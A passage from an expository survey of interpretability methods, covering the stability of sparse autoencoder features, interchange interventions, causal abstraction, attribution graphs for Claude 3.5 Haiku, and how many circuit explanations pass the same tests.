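Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seeds and paired their latents. Each latent has one vector that the SAE uses to detect it and another, its dictionary direction, that the SAE uses to rebuild the activation. They counted a latent as shared if matching by either vector gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each,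 trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of them. Two with about 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents had good labels. For example, the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" predicted one latent's activity well. A good label is weak evidence that a latent is real, since even SAEs trained on networks with random weights can get plausible labels. But it suggests that any single run misses things other runs would find.

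Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. *TopK* SAEs, which keep the k strongest latents for each input and set the rest to zero, overlapped less than older SAEs that penalise total activity.

The choice of k can greatly affect how many latents recur across SAEs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m for each of three values of k. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs. The share of stable latents was 64.2 per cent at k = 64, 55.7 per cent at k = 128 and 3.4 per cent at k = 256. Most latents in the k = 256 SAEs never became active, but even among those that did, only about 16 per cent were stable.

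Lim and colleagues also found that the stable latents can largely be predicted from a single run. The best single predictor was *neighbour crowding*, the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. When a stable latent was compared with an unstable one, the stable latent was more crowded about 82 per cent of the time. Activation frequency identified the stable latent only 61 per cent of the time, while six statistics together identified it 87 per cent of the time. Lim and colleagues had expected stable latents to be less crowded, because every run would have to find an isolated direction, whereas different runs could find different directions in a crowded region. They suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that every run represents with many latents.

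Some of the disagreement between runs may exist only because training stopped too early. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows how many latents had a close match in the reference for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits activity across a batch of inputs, and ReLU SAEs are the older type.

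| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The SAEs rebuilt activations almost as well as the reference long before their latents matched it, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the same features. The true overlap may be even lower, because the two SAEs seem to have started from the same random numbers. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper prints as examples, the latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would otherwise be very unlikely.

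Ghosh and colleagues prove that the lists converge with enough data, but they assume that all the best solutions contain the same features. More data can therefore help SAEs find a unique list if one exists, but the theorem doesn't prove that one does.

The 0.7 threshold used in nearly all of these comparisons is also lenient, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. In the example of the two dictionaries, (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 are 45 degrees apart, so "wine" and "French wine" would count as the same feature. A match does still show that two latents are related, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never come this close by accident. Lim and colleagues also compared when matched latents were active. The median correlation was 0.90 for k = 64 and k = 128, so most matched latents in their study were responding to the same text.

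### What the runs have in common

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an SAE trained with another random seed. The average was about 75 per cent, but few latents were near it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. This average looks much better than the 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, though the studies used different models and dictionary sizes.

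Removing the stable latents, the ones that kept reappearing, harmed both the reconstruction and the model's prediction of the next word far more than removing unstable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often. Unstable latents tended to respond to superficial things such as punctuation and fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatically written labels, compared with 11 per cent of those for stable latents.

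Individual unstable latents did not reappear, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not random. They used roughly 60 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable latents. Dictionaries A and B are related in the same way, since both cover the whole plane but use different axes.

So far, researchers have shown only that the region as a whole is the same in every run. It takes up more than half the available dimensions, so it is much too big to be an item on a list. A defender of matching might still treat regions as the real units and axes as optional, which Joshi and colleagues' geometric definition of a feature as a subspace would allow. But researchers would then have to show that the large region breaks up into small ones that are also the same in every run.

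*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) treats disagreement between runs as a fault in the method that researchers should try to fix. If the features change with every run, nobody can replicate a circuit built from them, and researchers have to relabel the features each time they train an SAE. Song and colleagues measure consistency by finding the best one-to-one pairing between the features in two dictionaries and averaging the pairs' cosine similarities, ignoring signs. TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations scored 0.80.

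Making a dictionary more consistent doesn't have to make it worse. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the latents that reappeared most often across runs. After some further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones.

Consistency is a sensible goal for these practical reasons, but it doesn't show that the matching view is right. Suppose every SAE trained on the wine passages learned two entries, "wine" and "French wine". They would be perfectly consistent, but only because training favored storing "French wine" as a unit in all of them, and the model might still use "French" separately. To support matching, the features would also have to stay the same when researchers changed the corpus and the dictionary size, and be the ones the model uses.

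### When is the list provably unique?

Song and colleagues base their optimism partly on a theorem about sparse coding, the mathematics of describing data with a few entries from a dictionary. Its main assumption, the *spark condition*, is that no activation has two different descriptions using k entries or fewer. For k = 2, the dictionary that contains "wine", "French" and "French wine" violates this condition, because (2, 2) can be described as either "wine" plus "French" or "French wine" alone. Under the theorem, two dictionaries that satisfy the condition are the same, apart from the order and scale of their entries, if both exactly describe a sufficiently varied set of activations using at most k entries per activation.

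The requirement that activations be sufficiently varied is demanding. For a dictionary of n entries, the theorem guarantees uniqueness with a suitable set of k·C(n, k)² activations, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries out of n. When Song and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 16 known features, three of them active at a time, the formula gave 940,800 activations. Their TopK SAE did very well with only 50,000, scoring 0.97 for similarity to the true features, so the theorem may require many more activations than are needed. But for an SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 64, the required number has more than 360 digits, so the theorem gives no assurance about real SAEs.

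On the artificial data, TopK SAEs did much better than standard ones, which scored 0.63. On real models, Paulo and Belrose, like Ghosh and colleagues, found that standard SAEs agreed more between runs than TopK SAEs did. The results may differ because the artificial test gave the TopK SAE the right number of entries and the right k, which nobody knows for a language model.

The theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) notes that other classical results typically assume that features occur independently and that their directions overlap little. Features of real text are often far from independent. For example, "French" and "wine" appear together much more often than chance would predict. Anyone using these theorems to defend the matching view would have to show that a model's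 activations come close enough to meeting their assumptions.

### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) try to defend a unique list. They assume that a model builds each activation from at most K of M atomic features, that the features can be recovered from the activation, and that every combination of K features occurs in enough different proportions. They prove that no other dictionary of the same kind can describe every activation exactly using fewer than K entries per activation. Any dictionary with fewer than M entries in total needs at least 2K of them for some activations.

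Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk from her window every day. She could invent the word "sidewalktree" to save effort. But to mention a tree on its own, she would need a phrase like "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which is no shorter than using separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk". Dictionary B describes wine that isn't French in the same roundabout way. An invented word saves effort if the speaker rarely needs its parts separately, but the theorem rules this out by assuming that all the combinations occur.

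The theorem assumes that atomic features exist, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove this. To test the theory, they prove that, under further conditions, a sparse dictionary too small to hold every atom will still learn the most common ones, and larger dictionaries will keep these and add rarer ones. They call this the *recovery principle*. It implies that SAEs of different sizes, or trained on different data, should share many features. It also implies that if a broad feature splits into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, the broad one should eventually return.

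They tested these predictions with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two *embedding models*, which turn a text into a single vector that a search engine, for example, can compare with the vectors of other texts.

- About 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE.
- SAEs trained on different datasets shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most, gave at most 15 per cent and usually none.
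- A feature for texts beginning with "a" got worse as the SAEs grew and then recovered in the largest ones.

When the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest, the "a" feature never got worse, so there was no recovery. This suggests that some of the splitting that seemed to be evidence against a unique list came from forcing SAEs to use too few latents.

These results are evidence against the idea that SAE features are mostly accidents of training, but they are less clearly evidence that the features belong to the model. Any large collection of texts has common topics, and a method that produces sparse descriptions might find them repeatedly, regardless of what the model did with them. The comparison with principal component analysis can't rule this out, because that method doesn't produce sparse descriptions. A better comparison would be with SAEs trained on something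 without learned features, such as a network with random weights. The theory would support the matching view much more strongly if the same atoms also appeared inside models that write text, under a stricter threshold than 0.7, and if those models were shown to compute with them.

### Failing to find a list and having none

The experiments with different sizes and seeds show that current SAEs don't find a unique list of features, but one may still exist. Gerasimov and colleagues also ran their test on artificial data that they had built from known features, so there was a correct list to find. When those features lay in a small enough subspace, the SAEs found the subspace but learned different directions within it on different runs. The kind of instability seen in GPT-2 can therefore occur even when a correct list exists.

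Showing that a model has no single correct list of features would take different evidence. The most promising candidates are features that don't seem to be single directions. Leask and colleagues mention, for example, that GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a loop. The seven points define a plane, but two researchers could draw axes on that plane at different angles and describe the points equally well. If the model uses only positions around the loop, then it represents the days by those positions and not by either pair of axes.

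Models may well have both kinds of structure. Some latents reappear in nearly every run and affect the model's predictions, and the matching view is still a reasonable guess for these. A researcher who names one of the other latents has probably chosen one set of axes among several. Her label may still be accurate, but finding the latent with an SAE isn't enough to show that it is one of the model's units.

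To find out whether a model uses "French" separately from "wine", a researcher has to change one without changing the other and see what the model does. Comparing more dictionaries won't settle which latents are of which kind, because even latents that are active on exactly the same text in every run might play no part in the model's answers.

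## How interventions test an explanation against the mechanism

An explanation can leave out most of a model and still make a testable prediction. It has to identify a part of the model, describe what that part does, and predict how changing that part will affect the output. It doesn't have to describe the rest of the computation, because the model carries that out during the test.

Suppose a network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. One researcher thinks a certain group of neurons halfway through holds a + b, and that later layers add c. Her colleague thinks the same group holds b + c, and that later layers add a. Both predict 6 for (1, 2, 3) and 16 for (4, 5, 7), and they will agree on every other input because the order of addition doesn't change the total.

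To find out who is right, they run the network on (4, 5, 7) and record the state of the group. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the group's state with the recorded one. If the group holds a + b, it now holds 4 + 5 = 9, so the later layers add 3 and output 12. If it holds b + c, it now holds 5 + 7 = 12, so the later layers add 1 and output 13.

This swap is an *interchange intervention*, with (1, 2, 3) as the *base* input and (4, 5, 7) as the *source*. Neither researcher needs to know how the neurons encode a number, because moving the whole pattern of activation moves whatever information it carries. A researcher chooses only which neurons to move, and the network computes the output. She therefore can't make a bad explanation fit by choosing a rule that does the adding itself, as she could in the clock example.

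One swap may not be enough to determine what the group holds. An output of 13 would also fit the hypothesis that it holds a + c, because 4 + 7 = 11 and the later layers would add 2. Repeating the swap with a second source distinguishes the two hypotheses.

| What the group holds | Output with source (4, 5, 7) | Output with source (4, 8, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 13 | 16 |
| a + c | 13 | 13 |
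| a + b + c | 16 | 19 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |

### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple description is true of a more detailed system. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) offer it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, treating both the network and its explanation as *causal models*. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable's value from the others. The low-level model L is the network, with a variable for every neuron. The high-level model H is the explanation, which for the adding network might have variables for a, b, c, the partial sum and the output.

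An *alignment* links the two models. It assigns a group of neurons to each variable of H, along with a function that turns the group's activations into a value of that variable. The groups don't overlap, and neurons that the explanation doesn't mention go into a leftover group. Together, these functions give a map τ from states of the network to states of the explanation, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the explanation. If L_i is the state of the network after an intervention i, then H is an abstraction of L when

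τ(L_i) = H_ω(i) for every intervention i that ω covers.

A researcher gets the same result whether she intervenes on the network and translates the outcome into the explanation's terms, or translates the intervention and carries it out in the explanation.

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment is a combination of three simplifications: ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and treating several values as the same. Ignoring variables is a kind of selection, and the other two set the level of detail, which is part of framing. The equation can hold exactly even when an alignment uses all three, so an explanation can be highly selective and still be accurate in everything it claims.

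It is easy to simplify too much, as one of their own examples shows. A toy network finds the larger of two positive numbers with three units,

Y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), Y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), Y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2),

and outputs half their sum. For (5, 3) the units are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues reduce Y1 and Y2 to a single yes-or-no variable for whether x1 is at least as large as x2. The simplified model outputs x1 if the answer is yes and x2 if it is no. They present this as an abstraction of the network, and it gives the right output for every pair of numbers.

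But the simplified model fails an interchange intervention, so it doesn't meet their definition. On the input (1, 4), Y1 and Y2 are 0 and 3. If we insert these values into a run on (5, 3), the yes-or-no variable changes to no, and the simplified model predicts 3. The network outputs (0 + 3 + 8)/2 = 5.5 because it uses the size of the difference between the numbers, which the yes-or-no variable leaves out.

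### Scoring the swaps

An explanation of a real network will rarely pass every test, so researchers usually report its *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA). This is the proportion of swaps for which the explanation predicts the right output:

IIA = E_{i∼P} 1[out(τ(L_i)) = out(H_ω(i))].

Here P is the distribution from which the researcher draws swaps, E is the average over that distribution, "out" picks the output, and 1[…] is 1 when the equation in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the base and the source are always the same input, swapping changes nothing, and the IIA is the explanation's ordinary accuracy.

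*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, counts each matching swap as evidence for the explanation. The strength of that evidence depends on the swap, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate. Suppose the adding network holds a + b, and someone tests the false hypothesis that it holds b + c. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, the false hypothesis correctly predicts 6.7 per cent of the outputs by chance. If they are random zeros and ones, it correctly predicts 37.5 per cent. If the base and the source differ only in b, it predicts every output correctly. An IIA score therefore means little unless we know which swaps produced it and how well rival explanations would have scored on them.

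An average can also hide errors concentrated in one kind of input. A score of 95 per cent might come from scattered errors or from an explanation that never works for negative numbers. Geiger and colleagues mention an alternative from Beckers and colleagues, who take the largest error over all interventions instead of an average.

The clock network shows another limitation of comparing only outputs. If we insert the state from 9 + 5 into another run, both explanations predict an answer of 2. The definition of abstraction is stricter because it also requires comparing the intermediate states, where the two explanations differ.

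A swap can also fail because the researcher swapped the wrong values. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. It stores the inputs in two units, but along axes tilted by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mixture of both. Suppose we run it on (1, 0) and want to insert the second input from (0, 1), which should change the output to 1. Swapping the second unit leaves the output at 0, as if the network didn't store the second input. A *distributed interchange intervention* rotates the values back by 20 degrees, swaps the second one and restores the tilt, which changes the output to 1.

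Features in language models are often directions that span many neurons, so a method called distributed alignment search learns which directions to swap. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits Wu and colleagues with scaling the method to large language models. However, a search with enough freedom may find directions that make several explanations pass the test.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

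Researchers need a hypothesis before they can run these tests. The best-known way to get one for a large model is to draw an *attribution graph*, in which arrows show how features influence one another on a single prompt. The Dallas diagram is an attribution graph. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Haiku might have inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences in training.

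The researchers labelled the features and grouped related ones by hand. In the resulting diagram, the "Dallas" group activates the "Texas" group, and the "Texas" and "capital" groups together lead to "say Austin". The "capital" group also activates a "say a capital" group, which promotes "say Austin" too. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku reasons in two steps on this prompt but also uses a shortcut.

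The researchers first tested the diagram by inhibiting one group at a time, which means setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku's answers were no longer capitals.

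For the swap, they repeated the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a "California" group where the "Texas" group had been. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

If Haiku had used only a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, it should still have answered "Austin", since the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The result is therefore good evidence for an intermediate step involving the state. It is weaker evidence of how much that step normally contributes compared with the shortcut. The researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, whereas a strict interchange intervention would have copied the exact values from the Oakland run. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, that they often have to activate inserted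 features much more strongly than usual. Strong enough activation could override a shortcut that contributes substantially to the answer in an ordinary run.

The Dallas case is also one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The network behind the diagram

Ameisen and colleagues call the substitute network behind the Dallas graph a *replacement model*. A language model like Haiku consists mainly of attention layers, which move information between the words of a text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each word. The replacement model keeps the attention layers but replaces the MLPs' neurons with the features of a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all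 later ones. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of every MLP with only a few active features. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

The imitation is far from perfect. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent for Haiku and 11.5 per cent for a smaller, 18-layer research model. For the smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues also found that the replacement's first choice for the next token matched the original's half the time. They excluded easy tokens by testing only those that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

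The researchers therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt before they draw a graph. They fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. These patterns determine how much information moves from one word to another. The researchers also add an *error term* for whatever the transcoder got wrong. If part of an MLP's output is 10 and the features add up to 8, the error term is 2. This *local replacement model* produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. But this agreement isn't evidence that the graph is right, because the researchers added the missing amounts themselves.

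Error terms are nodes in the graph with arrows leading out but none leading in. Nobody knows what they stand for or what produced them. In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, the researchers could trace 61 per cent of the influence on the answer back to the words of the prompt and the rest only to error terms. Another graph covered the model's refusal of a prompt that used scrambled spelling to ask for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

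Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap in the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on text following the letter B. It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on attention.

The graph can also have fewer steps than the original computation. In one puzzle, the model has to match Copenhagen to a country as Zagreb is matched to Croatia. A graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version moved them all to the first layer. This made the graph easier to read, but it would misrepresent the model if the model builds up the signal over several layers. Similarly, the two steps in the Dallas diagram connect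 groups of features, and Haiku may spread each step over many layers. A defender of the matching view has to count this difference in steps as a mismatch. On the representation-as view, it is an error only if the key defines each arrow as a single step in the original.

### A model organism for a model

Šekrst and Geld conclude that an explanation drawn from such a graph first of all explains the replacement model. They compare this model to a *model organism*, such as the mice that biologists study to learn about people. Results from mice apply to people only if the two are alike in the relevant respects, and Šekrst and Geld think scientists often question this assumption but seldom test it.

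Ameisen and colleagues tested the local replacement model by making matching changes in it and the original model, then comparing the effects on activations. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. They also removed features from the original model one at a time, on 20 prompts, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence shown in the graph and the actual effect on other features. The replacement model therefore seems to predict the effects of a change fairly well soon after it, but poorly many layers later.

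Šekrst and Geld also object that researchers consider a transcoder faithful if its outputs match the original model's, even though their mechanisms may differ. Training requires more, because the transcoder has to reproduce the output of each MLP along the way. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect match on the training data would not guarantee the same mechanism.

Lindsey and colleagues used the substitute to form their hypothesis but tested it by making changes in Haiku itself, which is the best answer to the worry. If the Texas step had existed only in the transcoder, there would have been little reason to expect those changes to make Haiku answer "Sacramento."

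Some results of these experiments are better evidence than others. During an intervention, the researchers fix the outputs of the MLPs over a range of layers at precomputed values. If the graph has a direct arrow from one feature to another within that range, changing the first necessarily changes the second as predicted. The drop in "Texas" after the researchers inhibited "Dallas" may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems. The method doesn't guarantee any particular final answer, and Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the output as their most important evidence.

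According to Šekrst and Geld, measuring the effect in the original model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the features that researchers manipulate still belong to the transcoder. Activating the California features adds vectors to Haiku's internal state. The answer "Sacramento" shows what those vectors do in Haiku, but not that Haiku treats them as a unit. The researchers could avoid the transcoder by copying Haiku's own activations from the Oakland prompt. But those activations might also carry information about Oakland or the answer, so it would be harder to tell which part changed the output.

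### The role and the name

Passing such a test supports an explanation's selection and the causal role it attributes to the selected part. In the Dallas case, the Texas features affect the answer as a step between the city and the capital. Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding more than this. For example, changing an activation may make a model refuse every request that researchers tested but not new jailbreaks.

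The test is much weaker evidence that the name is apt. The intervention uses only vectors, and Haiku would have answered "Sacramento" whatever the researchers had called them. The researchers predicted the capital of California because they took the features to stand for states, but other names would have led them to the same prediction. One of the features in the "Texas" group, for example, responds to text about law and government in Texas. This narrower meaning made no difference on the Dallas prompt, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that it could be important on others.

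Researchers can also easily make up an explanation once they know the result. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku computes 36 + 59, they suppressed the features for the final 6, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. Adding 9 to itself and keeping the last digit of 18 would explain this change, but it doesn't explain what happened when they suppressed the final 9. The answer should then have been 92, but it was 91. Lindsey and colleagues guard against this by choosing their labels and groups before they measure the effects of an intervention.

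A wrong label can still pass an intervention test. Ameisen and colleagues at first took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", when it actually detected a number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. Under either label, suppressing the feature during 36 + 59 should disturb the last digit of the answer. Suppressing it during 27 + 48 could tell the labels apart, because that sum also ends in 5 but neither number ends in 6 or 9. For addition, the researchers could check the feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, but nobody can list every text that might activate a feature labelled "Texas".

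## How many explanations pass the same tests?

After one swap in the network that adds a, b and c, the group of neurons could still have held either b + c or a + c. Joshi and colleagues use *equivalence class* for a set of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart with the interactions available so far. Something is *identifiable* if all the remaining hypotheses agree on it. After the first swap, it was identifiable that the group's content depended on c, because both hypotheses include c, but not whether it depended on b.

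Researchers who write about *the* circuit for a task assume that only one explanation passes their tests, or that all the explanations that pass differ only trivially.

### Three rungs of evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks causal questions on a three-rung ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to a model that refuses harmful requests.

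| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is readable from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Does replacing those activations change how often it refuses? | Changes here alter refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
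| Counterfactual | For one jailbreak that worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | That change would have caused a refusal on that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on the next. As with the part-of-speech probe on BERT, being able to predict refusal from some activations doesn't show that the model uses them to refuse. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent words and separately affect both the activations and the refusal. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and judged that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence showed.

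They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable, which seems too pessimistic for the simplest ones. A researcher can run a network again on the same prompt with one activation changed and everything else the same, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and not take it on the same morning. It is harder to test counterfactuals about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it had represented the request as harmful. The researcher needs an alignment map to know which change in the activations corresponds to representing a request as harmful.

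An intervention can show that replacing certain activations is enough to change the model's behaviour, but replacing others may be enough too.

### Counting explanations in small networks

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations that pass the usual tests, using networks small enough to try nearly every candidate. The networks compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

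One approach was to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues deleted parts of a network and checked whether the rest still gave the right answers. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, 85 different circuits got every answer right. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. For example, a neuron that computes a + b takes the values 0, 1 and 2. With a cut-off between 0 and 1 it is an OR gate, and with a cut-off between 1 and 2 it is an AND gate. Even counting only readings that were consistent with the rest of the circuit, they found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

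The other approach started with an algorithm and used interchange interventions to test which neurons implement it. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the same network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

They repeated the searches on networks with different random seeds. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70 per cent of the network.

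But many of these explanations may not conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. Suppose a network has four units, which compute "a or b", "a and b", "a but not b" and "b but not a". It adds the outputs of the other three units, subtracts the output of "a and b", and outputs yes if the total is above 0.5. The total is 2 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Deleting either the first two units or the last two lowers the 2 to 1 and leaves the 0 unchanged, so the network's outputs stay the same. The network therefore contains two perfect circuits that use different algorithms.

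Each pair of units is enough on its own, but a further intervention shows that the network uses both pairs. If we run the network on (0, 0) and insert the state of either pair from a run on (1, 0), the answer changes from no to yes.

The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they had already passed intervention tests. But XOR has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, which gives only 16 pairs of base and source inputs, so there are few tests that a false explanation could fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four.

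They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. The part they searched was about as small as the XOR networks, so the result is weak evidence about language models. The experiments do show that an explanation can pass the standard tests without being the only one that passes, and Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects this problem to disappear in large models has to explain why.

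### When the alignment map does the work

Distributed alignment search uses an alignment map to recode the network's state before each swap, and reverses the recoding afterwards. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if all reversible maps are allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions.

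- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that insert values the network or algorithm could produce from actual inputs, the kind researchers normally use. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the networks behind language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption before training, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

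The adding network shows how such a map could work. Suppose a layer holds a + b, along with traces of the three separate numbers, and someone wants to show that it holds b + c. Her map reads the numbers from the traces, computes b + c and stores the result in its own slot. When she takes that slot's value from (4, 5, 7) and swaps it into the code for (1, 2, 3), the slot contains 12, while the rest of the code still gives a as 1. Her false hypothesis therefore predicts an output of 13. She designs the map to turn this combination back into an activation from which the later layers produce 13, and by the third assumption such an activation exists. She can do the same for every other swap, so the map is in effect a giant lookup table. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting.

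The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps. In the first task, a small network received four items and had to classify whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" had the same truth value. With linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of two plausible algorithms fell considerably by the third layer, but with non-linear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer, so a researcher could no longer use it to tell where the network computed the equalities. Even in an untrained network, the most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80 per cent, where guessing gives about 50. For a third algorithm, every map stayed near 50 per cent. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists for this algorithm too, and further experiments suggested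 that the trained maps fell short because they were too small.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences about two people, such as Juana and Kristi, with the name of the one receiving a gift. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and uses it to pick one. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. These models couldn't do the task, which violates the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover this result. A model with random weights hasn't learned an algorithm for finding the recipient of a gift, so the map must have supplied it.

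### Patches through a dormant pathway

A linear map with only one direction can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a simple example. A network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output is always x. The first value has no connection to the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 on every input.

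Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the state from a run on 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The patch makes the first two values add up to 5, as they do in the source, and leaves their difference at 1. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by using the variation in the disconnected value to activate the dormant one, which makes it look as if this direction carries the input when it doesn't.

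Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, on the same kind of sentence about two people. They looked for a direction that carried the order of the names and measured how much patching it reduced the right name's lead over the wrong name in the model's scores. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the wrong name scores higher on average. The *residual stream* in the table is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

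| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

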